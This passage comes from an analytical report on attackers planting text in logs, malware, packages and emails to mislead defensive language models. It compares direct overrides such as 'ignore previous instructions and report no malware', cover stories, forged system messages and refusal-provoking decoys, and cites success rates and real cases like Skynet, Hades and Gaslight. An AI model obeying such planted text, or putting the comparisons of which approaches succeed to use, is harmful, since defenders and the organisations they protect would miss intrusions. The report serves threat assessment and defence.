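Choi and colleagues saw cover stories backfire in small pilot tests. When the story contradicted the rest of the file, the model treated the program as disguised. Repeated legal text and clumsy padding also drew its attention. The samples were too small to estimate a rate, but the results suggest that an intruder who copies someone else's story into a different program risks a mismatch that the original author didn't.

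Dedicated filters vary just as much. Shah found that Microsoft's filter for such attacks caught one of 32 planted texts in logs and Google's caught none, although both caught the same texts outside the logs. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, using a screening layer that makes extra calls to the model. The open model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, detected 25% of 200 hostile log entries by itself and 94.5% with the layer, which wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary entries.

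The screen raised the median time per entry from 0.3 to 14 seconds, which is too slow for a SOC that wants to screen every log line. A faster version took 0.18 seconds but caught only 58% of the hostile entries. Most of those entries contained general prompts for getting a model to break its safety rules, so the rates may differ for a short note that calls an alert harmless.

These results mean that *d*, the added risk of exposure in the earlier gain formula, could be far above the 5% that made an attempt worthwhile in the first example. But a model's remark about planted text exposes the intruder only if somebody acts on it. Shah's agents were debugging software faults, and an engineer who read such a remark might not pass it to the security team.

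### When the model is one layer among several

Most of these experiments end when the model answers, but Canale also measured what happened to the attack afterwards. In his full simulated pipeline, ordinary detection methods found 127 of 209 attacks. Fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, so 102 of the 127 reached a person regardless of the model's answer. Only the other 25 depended on Gemini 4's answer, and it missed none of them.

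The attacker who could retry then tried to get the alerts from seven attacks closed in this pipeline. He got Gemini 4 to close two alerts, but each attack had raised another alert that he couldn't influence, so analysts still heard about all seven. If an attack raises two alerts and a planted text has an independent 17% chance of closing each one, it closes both about 3% of the time.

Seven cases can't rule out a substantial risk. If the attacker succeeded 20% of the time, there would still be about a 21% chance of seven straight failures. The simulated network also had unusually complete logs, and the same detection methods found very little in real login records. A company with worse logs might get only one alert about an attack, and planted text could lead the model to close it. In three new simulations, Gemini 4 missed four attacks without any planted text, so the layers around it don't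 stop every mistake.

None of these studies included human review, so they don't show whether working analysts would check a misleading summary against the original log. Review could remove most of the effect if analysts check carefully, or very little of it if they have hundreds of summaries to get through.

Retries raised the attacker's success rate against flash-lite from 22% on the first attempt to 56% within eight. Eight independent attempts at 22% each would have succeeded in 86% of cases, so the lower figure suggests that some cases fail however often the attacker tries. Real intruders rarely see the verdict on an alert, so the first-attempt rate is more realistic for logs.

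None of these studies gives a success rate for a commercial SOC product. Tenable's test of Gemini Cloud Assist and Seymour's work in a production SIEM show that the attack can be tried on real systems. Nakajima also cites a report from the security company Sygnia that comments in a script misled an AI summary written for analysts. But a successful demonstration could come from a product that fails in one of every two attempts or one of every 200.

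### What the rates mean for an intruder's choice

An intruder can learn from the published studies which kinds of text to avoid, but not how often his text will succeed against his target. In Nakajima's results, planted text worked on qwen3-235B nearly every time when the questions were casual, but failed in every trial when the prompt demanded a strict format. This suggests that the defender's hidden prompt matters more than the experiments on Google's file-type model implied. An intruder who tested his text against many guessed prompts would discover this problem, but he might not find a text that works on all of them.

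Direct overrides are the easiest attempts to make, since anyone can copy one, but they are also the least likely to work and almost never succeeded in these tests of defensive tasks. A convincing cover story takes more care to write, but an intruder can reuse it in many files. If intruders learned from results, they would gradually move from overrides to cover stories, but they get so little feedback that the change may be slow.

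The model's ordinary mistakes also matter, because planted text can hurt an intruder only if the model would otherwise have missed them. In one of Canale's early tests with no planted text, Gemini 4 left 12 of 39 detected attacks without an alert, and flash-lite left 17.

In Canale's test of first attempts, planted text got about six attacks past flash-lite that would otherwise have been caught, while 19 others would have got through without it. If the text had turned more than a third of those 19 into alerts, the attacker would have lost more attacks than he gained. Against Gemini 4, the text got about four extra attacks through, and only four others would have got through without it. Even if it had exposed all four of those, the attacker would have lost only about as many attacks as he gained.

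A better model can make planting text more worthwhile even as it lowers the chance of success, because it leaves the intruder with less to lose. Canale didn't measure how often the text exposed an attack that the model would have missed, and the comparison leaves out the text's exposure to rules, searches and analysts.

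## Observed attempts: case reports and counts

Since early 2025, text aimed at defensive language models has turned up in malware from several unrelated sources, including groups aligned with North Korea and Russia, and possibly in phishing emails. These cases show that some intruders target defensive models, but they are much weaker evidence of how often intruders try and almost no evidence of how often they succeed.

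### An unfinished prototype

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a website that runs files past many antivirus products and shares them with security researchers. The program's author had named it Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a direct override in the program, text instructing any model that read the code to ignore its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware.

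The rest of the program looked half-finished. It collected private login keys from the computer but only printed them on the screen without sending them anywhere, and it set up resources that it never used. Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the override and continued the analysis.

Nobody has connected Skynet to a victim. The person who uploaded it may have been its author, a researcher, or someone who found the file. Check Point Research could only guess that the motive was practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement. So Skynet is good evidence that somebody had the idea by mid-2025, but not that any intruder had used it.

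### Stolen accounts and poisoned packages

A year later, attackers put similar text into malware that they spread through PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. Security companies call this campaign Hades and treat it as part of a longer series of attacks known as Shai-Hulud and Miasma. The attackers used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of real packages, and added lookalikes whose names were one typo away from those of popular packages. The malware stole passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from programmers' machines.

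Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reports that the file containing the stealer began with a long comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. The comment contained fake system instructions for a model, along with material that safety rules forbid the model to discuss. If a scanner feeds the beginning of each file to a model, the model might refuse or give a muddled answer before it reaches the malicious code.

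StepSecurity describes the text in this campaign differently, as an instruction to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. The two aims conflict, because a model that refuses to answer doesn't produce a clean report. The attackers may have included both, hoping one would work, or the two companies may have emphasised different parts of the same comment.

Attackers used this text in real attacks. StepSecurity counted at least 29 affected packages in a second wave on 8 June 2026, according to SecurityWeek. It is less clear whether the text helped the attackers. Socket calls it "not a magical bypass" because fixed rules, checks on the code's structure and observation of its behaviour all still work.

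Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that the attackers published six of the packages in under a minute and that the company quarantined all six within half an hour. The attackers uploaded them with software that Python developers don't normally use for this, a warning sign that no comment inside the package could remove. The quick quarantine doesn't prove that the comment failed, because the comment could have misled a model while a different check caught the package.

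### Thirty-eight fake error messages

The most elaborate text so far comes from a Mac backdoor, a program that gives an outsider lasting control of a computer. Somebody uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and Apple added detection for it to the Mac's built-in malware protection in early June. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by SentinelOne's research arm SentinelLABS, reports that the backdoor can copy the user's browser data and password store and lets the operator type commands on the machine.

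It also contains 38 fabricated system messages about expired logins, full disks, insufficient memory and operations that kept failing. Their formatting imitates the way an automated analysis tool wraps a file before passing it to a model, so the messages seem to come from the tool rather than the file. SentinelLABS believes they were meant to make a model abandon, shorten or refuse its analysis. Forged structure of this kind worked well against log summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

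Whoever wrote the messages seems to have known roughly how such tools build their prompts, but nothing in the program shows whether the messages were tested on one. SentinelLABS has high confidence that the malware belongs to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea, because Apple's detection rules group it with other North Korean samples.

It is less certain that anybody used this copy in an attack. SentinelLABS names no victim and worked from the code alone, because the sample lacked the settings that the operator supplies when the program starts. As late as 23 June, the static engines on VirusTotal still didn't detect the file, but this is poor evidence that the planted text had any effect, since engines that match known code shouldn't be affected by a fake error message.

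The text's intended target also differs from the SOC model in the opening example. SentinelLABS thinks the text targets the tools analysts use to take apart a suspicious file, often at a security company and perhaps weeks after an intrusion. Delaying that work might delay a detection rule that would protect later victims. The intruder gains nothing from the delay in a SOC that has already seen the program behave like data-stealing malware.

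### A comment in a script used against Ukraine

ESET's GuardBreaker case links planted text to a known group and an actual target. The group, UAC-0099, put a decoy request for help with a nuclear weapon into a script that installed the group's malware. ESET had published the finding by the end of August 2026. Help Net Security reports that UAC-0099 typically targets the transport and energy sectors.

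ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group was allowing for an AI system in the target's defences. That may be true, but the group could have added the comment as a routine precaution, without knowing anything about this target. UAC-0099 took similar precautions in other recent attacks, where ESET says it checked whether certain analysis programs were running, such as IDA, which takes compiled code apart, and Wireshark, which records network traffic. ESET reports no sign that the comment worked.

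| Case | Made public | Who | Intended reader | Evidence of real use | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | June 2025 | Unknown | Models that analyse malware | None, and the program looks unfinished | Failed against two models in a test |
| Hades packages | June 2026 | Unidentified attackers | Scanners of software packages | Malicious versions of real packages on PyPI | None reported |
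| Gaslight | June 2026 | North Korea-aligned, with high confidence | Analysts' triage tools | Capable malware, but no named victim | None reported |
| GuardBreaker script | August 2026 | UAC-0099, Russia-aligned | Code scanners | An attack on a target in Ukraine | None reported |

Other cases are reported in less detail. SentinelLABS mentions that leaked code from the Shai-Hulud attacks contained a string intended to stop Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, from analysing it. The script behind Cloudflare's experiments was also found in the wild.

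After Skynet, most of the text in the table tries to stop the analysis by provoking a refusal or faking a breakdown. The experiments described earlier mostly measured whether a model classified something as harmless, so their success rates don't transfer to these cases. A refusal is probably easier to provoke than a false verdict, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. But it is also less useful to the intruder, because a pipeline may hold the file for a human to review.

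None of the four reports shows that the victim had a defensive language model. The closest thing to a documented effect is the misled AI summary in the Sygnia report that Nakajima cites.

### Eighty-four samples in four families

Fetterman provides the largest count of planted text in malware. Talos sorted its 84 samples into four families, which it calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

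FRUITSHELL came first, some months before Skynet. It is a short script, named for its fruit-themed variables, that connects a Windows computer to a remote operator. It begins with the false comment about prime numbers that other authors copied.

Talos found the nine copies of the comment, by at least four actors, in the 15 months after somebody first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal. None of the nine scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL, so the actors had copied only the comment. The most advanced actors put it in a collection of scripts that Talos calls ROZESHELL. The rate was about one copy every seven weeks, which is low given that the comment takes seconds to paste.

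It isn't clear how many of these people were criminals. Fetterman notes that Google's threat-intelligence group has reported FRUITSHELL in active use, whereas Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. Both could be right, since criminals often borrow testers' tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one text of this kind to a named instructor who teaches people to play the attacker in security exercises. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild.

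If that was the FRUITSHELL comment, some of the nine scripts may come from students or testers. A SOC's model would process their text just as it would a criminal's, but counting their scripts with those of real intruders would overstate how often intruders make an attempt. In that case, intruders may also be picking up the comment from course material, and they could do so without considering whether their victims use language models. That would weaken Fetterman's inference that people who plant such text believe a model will read it.

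In Talos's tests, the best techniques succeeded about 35% of the time once a model had received the text. At that rate, about 29 of the 84 samples would have succeeded if each had reached exactly one model. But the number of models each sample reached outside a laboratory may range from zero to dozens.

The number of samples is also a poor measure of how many people decided to plant text. A developer who rebuilds a program every day produces a new sample each time, and all of them contain the same comment. Eighty-four samples in four families could come from a few decisions or several dozen.

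### Novels and newsletters in phishing emails

Sublime Security's phishing cases provide a rate over time, which malware collections can't. Luke Wescott of Sublime told IT Brew that he had first seen hidden passages of harmless text about three months earlier and had counted "a few dozen" unique cases in the week of the interview. The senders set the text in a font too small for a person to see. One email contained an Adidas newsletter.

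At a few dozen unique cases a week, Sublime's count would pass Talos's 18-month total within about a month. Attempts might be far more common in email than in malware, or Sublime might just inspect a great deal of email. IT Brew gives no figure for how much Sublime inspects. A unique case might be one message to one person or a mailing to 50,000.

These cases are also doubtful as attempts on language models. The text contains no instructions and doesn't mention AI. A large amount of innocent text could also get a message past an older, simpler kind of filter that scores the words in it, so a sender trying to fool that kind of filter would write the same email. Wescott's view that the senders hope to fool an AI-based filter is still reasonable.

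Wescott hadn't seen the trick work, but that is only weak evidence that it fails. When it fails, Sublime's product has caught the message, so the company is well placed to notice. Sublime would have had much less reason to look at a message that got past both the filter and the recipient.

### What turns up on customers' machines

A file in a public repository may never have reached a victim. Unit 42's study of 405 malware samples that involve AI in some way shows how large the gap can be between the number of files collected and the number that reached victims. The samples include ransomware that calls a language model, programs with code that a model probably wrote, and ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in the filename, but the study doesn't concern planted text.

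Unit 42 looked for all 405 in Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR records and found 12 of them on customers' computers, or 3%. Between 15 and 20 appeared among the files that its products had forwarded from customers for analysis. The rest were mostly of three kinds:

- Researchers had published code to demonstrate a technique. Some of this ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can collect the money, and some programs attacked only the computer they were running on.
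- Companies had uploaded known samples to check whether their defences would catch them, often the same file several times during office hours.
- Criminals had put an AI company's name on conventional malware to make people install it.

The first two kinds probably occur among samples with planted text as well. Skynet looks like a demonstration, and every published case gives security teams a new file to test their products with. Each upload of that file adds to the number of submissions, though not to the number of distinct samples. Talos found a similar example in its wider research into malware and AI, a program called CLOSEDQUORUM that asks four language models what to do next. According to Help Net Security, Talos's copy had placeholder access keys and a dummy web address, so the researchers never saw it run against a live target.

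Unit 42 published its study in August 2026, but the records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025. A sample that first appeared after that couldn't be among the 12, however many machines it later infected. The records also come from one vendor's customers. They therefore don't fully support Unit 42's statement that about 97% of the samples exist only in repositories and test environments. For the same reasons, it would be a mistake to apply the 3% to Talos's 84 samples and conclude that two or three reached a victim.

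The number of files is a poor guide to the number of attacks, as the 12 samples show. Seven were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, which its developer built within six days. Another, a fake recipe application, appeared at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. Counting samples gives FunkSec seven times the weight of the recipe application, even though the application may well have affected more organisations.

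### The number of files searched

The rate behind Talos's 84 samples depends on the search that found them. If it covered *N* malicious files, a share *a* of them contained planted text, and the search recognised a share *f* of that text, then

number found = *N* × *a* × *f*

If the search covered 100,000 malicious files and recognised one in ten of the planted texts, *a* would be 0.84%, or about one file in 120. If it covered ten million files and recognised half of the planted texts, *a* would be about one file in 60,000. The same 84 samples therefore fit two rates that differ by a factor of 500, and the true rate could lie outside that range because these inputs are invented.

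The way Talos searches makes both *N* and *f* hard to estimate. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit that looks for signs of AI in information about files, such as the text inside them, their behaviour in a test environment and the labels that antivirus products give them. It uses up to 24 filters, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. This is a good way to find examples of planted text, but every file in the resulting collection matches, so there is no natural total to divide by.

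The filter is also more likely to catch a comment that opens with a greeting to language models than a cover story, which needn't mention AI at all. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a cover story misled Gemini 2.5 Pro far more often than a direct override did. A search for text addressed to AI will therefore tend to find the attempts least likely to work and miss better ones. Even a perfect search would leave some cases unclear, because malware authors also write false descriptions to fool people.

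Trends in the number of reports have the same weakness. Between June 2025 and September 2026, the published cases went from one odd prototype to a worm and two government-aligned groups. Over the same period, more companies began looking, and Talos has now released its toolkit publicly. Reports would have increased even if intruders' behaviour had stayed the same. But the kind of case also changed. The first was a program that nobody could connect to an attack, while later cases included text in malware that attackers were using. More searching doesn't easily explain that change, so attempts have probably become more common, but the size of the increase is unknown.

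### One campaign, many reports

Counting published reports would be worse than counting samples. Socket, StepSecurity, Endor Labs and several news sites all described the Hades campaign, and ESET also mentioned it in its article on GuardBreaker. A reader who collected articles about planted text could easily find half a dozen that trace back to the same comment.

Socket's total of 471 affected package versions could also be misread as a count of versions that contained the comment. The total covers the whole series of attacks, and 411 of the versions were on npm, the JavaScript equivalent of PyPI. Zscaler compared three waves in the series and found text aimed at model-based scanners only in Hades. If no other wave used such text, at most the 60 versions that were not on npm could have contained the comment, and in at least one of those the attackers had left out the file that the comment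 belongs to.

Claims also tend to get stronger as they pass from one source to another. IT Brew attributes Skynet to "threat actors", although Check Point Research did not know who wrote it or why. The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis*, an entry in an AI incident database whose explanations are AI-generated, classifies Gaslight as an incident that led to harm. Its explanation is that the planted text stopped AI tools from analysing the malware, which let it operate undetected. SentinelLABS reported only what the text seemed designed to do, and did not name a victim or a tool that had stopped working on the malware. Anyone who used that database to estimate how often planted text succeeds would count Gaslight as a success.

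### Successes that nobody notices

In every case in the table, a person eventually read the planted text and recognised its purpose. Attempts that succeed may go unreported if nobody checks the model's answer.

Suppose intruders make 100 attempts and 20 work. If researchers discover half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, they will know of 40 failures and two successes. The success rate would appear to be just under 5%, when it was actually 20%. If researchers discovered an even smaller share of the successes, they might see none. The lack of a reported effect in the table is therefore weak evidence that planted text fails against real defenders.

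The bias is probably smaller for files than for logs. A malicious file that gets past a scanner may stay in a repository for years, where a researcher can find it by searching for a known phrase. Another product may also catch the file at a different company and prompt someone to read it. A log entry exists only in the systems of the organisation that recorded it, so if a model closes the alert, the evidence may be gone within months.

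### Zero cases in logs

The attempts described here all involve files, software packages or emails, and none is a real intrusion in which someone planted text in a log for a SOC's model to read, as in the opening example. Tenable and Seymour showed that such text can reach models in real products, but they planted it themselves as part of their research.

This may mean that intruders rarely put such text in logs. They have reason to prefer files and emails, where it is more likely to reach a model and they sometimes get feedback. But outsiders also have far fewer chances to discover an attempt in a log. Anyone with access to VirusTotal can search other people's malware, but there is no comparable service for other companies' logs.

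A known number of examined intrusions would make the absence more informative. If a share *p* of intrusions contains planted log text, the chance that *n* independent intrusions contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with finding none, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. That makes *p* about 3/*n*. If investigators examined 300 intrusions and found no attempt, the rate is probably below 1%.

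This assumes that the investigators would have recognised every attempt. If they would have recognised only a share *c* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *c*).

| Intrusions examined, none with a recognised attempt | Upper limit if examiners recognise every attempt | If they recognise half | If they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 7.6% | 15% | 76% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
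| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The 38 in the top row comes from Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* (2026), which reviews a year of cases from the company's managed detection and response service, in which its analysts monitor customers' systems. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the analysts tagged 86 cases as involving AI. On a second look, 34 of these were genuine attacks, 25 involved developers using harmless tools, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Sophos added four cases from other investigations to the 34 attacks, for a total of 38.

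In 30 of the 38 cases, the attackers disguised malware as AI software, most often as Anthropic's Claude. Others involved poisoned packages, AI-themed phishing or malware that a coding assistant had helped to write. Sophos doesn't describe any of the 38 as involving text planted for a defender's model.

The limit of 7.6% doesn't apply to intrusions in general, because Sophos picked these cases for their connection with AI. The more useful *n* would be the service's entire caseload for the year. An analyst who noticed a message to a language model in a customer's logs would probably have tagged the case, so the absence of such a case among the 38 is some evidence that these messages were rare in the untagged cases. Sophos doesn't give the size of the caseload, but if it was 10,000, and analysts would have noticed and tagged one attempt in ten, the rate of attempts was probably below 0.3%.

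One in ten is a guess, and the right figure depends on where the intruder put the text. Sophos remarks that comments of any kind are rare in obfuscated malicious PowerShell scripts, so a comment addressed to a language model would stand out to an analyst who decoded the script. An analyst wouldn't notice a note in the user agent field of one web request among millions without a reason to open that entry. Analysts may have less reason to open individual entries when a model summarises the logs.

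Some requests are never examined. In one of Sophos's cases, the intruder broke into a financial company through SQL injection, much as in the opening example, by attacking a web application on a device that the monitoring service didn't cover. Sophos's analysts became involved only after he had moved to machines they monitored. Any note in his first requests would have been in the logs they were least likely to see.

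The formula also requires the intrusions to be independent. Suppose 100 crews carry out 3,000 intrusions, and each crew uses the same tools every time. If no crew's tools plant log text, the examiners have observed 100 independent choices, not 3,000. The upper limit on the share of crews that plant text is then about 3%, even if the examiners would recognise every instance. A single crew that adopts the practice could raise the rate per intrusion from zero to several per cent within weeks.

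## Incident data and history: ordinary evasion and earlier automated defences

Intruders have little reason to target a defensive language model if their usual methods already keep them hidden. Incident reports covering 2025 show how common those methods are, but not what intruders would do if those methods stopped working. The best guide to that is how attackers reacted to earlier automated defences, such as spam filters and the isolated machines on which defenders run suspicious files.

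### How intruders got in during 2025

Estimates of how many intrusions begin with stolen credentials range from 9% to 67%. The lowest is the figure for 2025 from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, as reported by SecurityWeek. Verizon's annual study of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches puts the share at 13%, according to Security Point Break (2026). Sophos (2026) traces 67% of the incidents its teams investigated to attacks on identity.

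These companies count different things. Sophos's category covers weak or missing multifactor authentication and poorly protected identity systems as well as stolen passwords. Mandiant lists voice phishing separately, at 11%, although a caller who talks a help desk into resetting someone's login also gets a valid account. Verizon's figure fell partly because the company changed how it classifies pretexting, in which an attacker lies about who he is.

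Exploited software flaws were the most common way intruders got in, according to both Mandiant (32%) and Verizon (31%, up from 20% a year earlier), but they accounted for only 16% of Sophos's cases. An intruder using an exploit has to send something to the victim's machine, as with the SQL injection in the opening example, and a log may record it. An intruder using a stolen login usually leaves only a username, an IP address and a time in the log.

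Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) notes that Mandiant's percentages cover only investigations in which investigators could identify how the intruder got in. The percentages therefore leave out the intruders who hid their entry best.

Criminals also move quickly once inside. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells EDR, reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes after first gaining access to move to a second computer, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion it saw, data theft began within four minutes. A planted note therefore doesn't have to mislead anyone for long. If a model downgrades an alert and an analyst corrects it an hour later, the average criminal has already reached a second computer. However, he would also have done so without a planted note in any SOC that takes an hour to read its alerts.

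Some groups break into networks and pass the access to others. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware itself. Mandiant therefore advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. Some teams leave these low-impact alerts to a model, so an intruder may gain more from a false "benign" label on a routine alert at the start of an intrusion than on an alarming one later.

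### What each method leaves for a model to read

CrowdStrike reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 79% in 2024 (CrowdStrike, 2025). Something in these intrusions must still have raised an alert for CrowdStrike to count them as detections. But they involved no malicious file, so any planted text has to go into things like commands and file names.

CrowdStrike found that intruders abused valid accounts in 35% of cloud incidents. When a login with a valid account raises no alert, planting text to mislead a language model that reviews alerts would have no effect.

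Other intruders work where defenders collect no records. Mandiant describes BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for network appliances that can't run EDR. Intrusions that used it lasted 393 days on average, longer than the 90 days for which organisations typically keep logs. Hypervisors, the programs that run many virtual machines on one physical computer, are often incompatible with EDR too. An intruder who controls one can copy a virtual machine's disk and take the company's account database from the copy, without touching the security software inside that virtual machine.

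Ransomware crews often switch EDR off, as Black Basta did with the tool described earlier. Many such tools install a genuine but flawed driver that Windows accepts, then use its privileges to stop the security software. The computer then sends no more EDR records. The shutdown can still raise an alert, because the EDR agent may report tampering before it stops, and Mandiant advises organisations to set an alarm for logs that end unexpectedly. An intruder could plant a note to explain the missing records, but the note would not affect a fixed rule that fires when records stop.

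| What the intruder does | What defenders receive | What planted text could do |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in with a valid account and behaves normally | Login records, usually no alert | Mostly draw attention |
| Uses the system's own tools | Commands, and an alert if a rule fires | Excuse the activity, in little space |
| Runs a malicious script or program | A file, and often an alert | Excuse the file, with plenty of space |
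| Works on an appliance or hypervisor without EDR | Often nothing | Nothing |
| Switches off EDR | Possibly one alert, then silence | Excuse the shutdown, if a model judges it |
| Deceives an employee by phone | A login or password reset | Nothing during the call |

Most of these methods lower *q*, the earlier formula's term for the chance that a model would have flagged the activity without planted text. In 48% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outsider or the intruder, so there was no internal detection for planted text to prevent.

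That share probably overstates how often intruders go unnoticed. Companies call in incident responders after serious intrusions, so the data may leave out intruders whom a model and an analyst stop in the first ten minutes. Those intruders would have gained the most from misleading the model. Incident reports therefore describe *q* for successful intruders, who have the least need for planted text.

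Email phishing fell from 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2024 to 6% in 2025, but CrowdStrike saw a 141% increase in spam over the same period. The fall in phishing cases therefore doesn't establish that intruders have less reason to mislead email filters. If senders are trying more and succeeding less, filters may be blocking them, which would give them a stronger reason to attack the filters. Or many may have switched to the phone, where there is no message to filter. Mandiant says live conversations resist automated controls better than email does.

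CrowdStrike reports that attackers put malicious prompts into legitimate generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. It doesn't describe any of the tools as defensive. The attackers used the victims' AI tools as they might use any other program they found there, so the figure isn't evidence of planted text.

Both Sophos and Mandiant played down AI's role in the intrusions of 2025. Sophos's *Nowhere, man* (2026) says that, apart from helping with phishing and other scams, AI didn't change the threat landscape as many had predicted. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. But Sophos's data end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December, before the Hades packages, Gaslight and the GuardBreaker script became public. The reports are therefore better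 evidence of how intruders succeed without planted text than of how common planted text is now.

### Attackers who skipped the mathematics

An attacker can calculate an input that fools a learned detector by using the model's gradient, which shows how much its error changes when each part of the input changes slightly. In the simplest version, which elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, include in their tests, the attacker computes

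*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇ₓ*J*)

Here *x* is the original input, *J* is the model's error and *ε* is the size of the change. Each part of the input moves a small step in whichever direction increases the error, until the model gives the wrong answer.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked whether criminals do anything like this. Their best evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which uses several image classifiers to recognise things like logos and login forms. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those that imitated the 40 most popular targets, its results were inconclusive for 9,174, which it passed to human analysts.

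Two of the researchers checked these pages for any that somebody might have designed to confuse the detector. They stopped at 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. All 100 could be explained without mathematics. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20, and removed both the logo and the name on six. The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so some pages used more than one.

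The 100 pages are 2.2% of those the researchers inspected, but this isn't the share of phishing pages that try to evade detection, because the sample contains only pages the detector couldn't classify with confidence. A perfect attack would have made the detector classify the page as legitimate with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they can't prove how a page was made without asking the attacker. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality? (2024)*, a later study that showed some of the pages to users, repeats this caveat. A blurred logo, for example, could be the result of carelessness by an attacker who didn't know about the detector.

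Other evidence points the same way, though it is thin. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Two years earlier, Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, poisoned training data or stolen models.

Attackers lack interest in models partly because a model is rarely the only obstacle. At Facebook, spam has to pass checks for automation, for fake or stolen accounts and for suspicious activity before a classifier checks its content. A blocked spammer can't tell which check caught him. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when the people it evaluates may not know whether, when or why it reacted. A SOC's triage model fits this description well.

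Cost is another reason, but the calculation is only a small part of it. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks "with no obvious watermarks". An intruder who copies the same planted sentence into every file leaves such a watermark.

The paper also examined a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams evaded every detector with every page. The winners sent the detectors only 320 queries but finished on the 42nd day, while a single competitor who sent 608 had finished by the 12th. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts leave out the time and expertise an attack takes. But the winners spent some of those 42 days waiting to see how others did, so the attack took them less work than the finishing date suggests.

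### Network detectors as a closer test

Software that looks for intrusions in network traffic is closer to a model that reads logs. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reviews attacks published since 2022 and identifies several practical obstacles.

Outsiders don't see the detector's output, so they can't use it to adjust their traffic and try again. They can train a substitute model, but only if they have similar data. They also have to turn the calculated change into real packets. If the calculation requires a longer maximum packet length, they have to lengthen a packet without breaking the attack, and the change has to survive the detector's processing. Frequently retraining the detector makes evasion even harder. In experiments, retraining weakened the evasion attacks even when the new training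 data contained no examples of them.

The most practical option is to change the traffic blindly and hope, which elShehaby and Matrawy say produces inconsistent results.

An intruder who plants text avoids the problem with packets, because he can write directly in a log field that the model may read. He also needs no mathematical skill. But he still can't see the model's answer, and a vendor that replaces its language model can undo his preparations, much as retraining a detector does. The lack of calculated attacks on network detectors is good evidence that being unable to see a detector's answer deters attackers, but it is weaker evidence about planted text, which takes almost no effort to try.

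The phishing data are less reassuring than the paper's title. Many of the pages look as if criminals had adapted them to evade a learned detector. The criminals used blurring and cropping because these were easy and worked. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that phishers have for decades used tricks to stop software from reading text in images. Attackers can therefore ignore gradients and still adapt a great deal by simple means, such as planting text.

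### Innocent words in spam

Spammers faced learned filters that read their words long before language models existed. Researchers proposed such filters in 1998, and the programmer Paul Graham made them popular in August 2002 with an essay called *A Plan for Spam*. A filter of this type learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the evidence. In the basic version,

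odds of spam = prior odds × product of [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

If the words in a message make it 1,000 times as likely to be spam as not, each added word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam divides those odds by ten. Three such words make the odds even, and a fourth makes the message ten times as likely to be legitimate. Real filters are harder to fool than this, partly because some, including Graham's, count only the words that most strongly indicate spam or legitimate mail. But spammers can try adding ordinary text, such as a paragraph from a novel, without knowing the formula.

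In the 2005 paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek described adding innocent words to spam as one of spammers' most common techniques. They tested it on two kinds of filter. An attacker with no feedback could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. Thirty words were enough if the attacker could send test messages and see the results.

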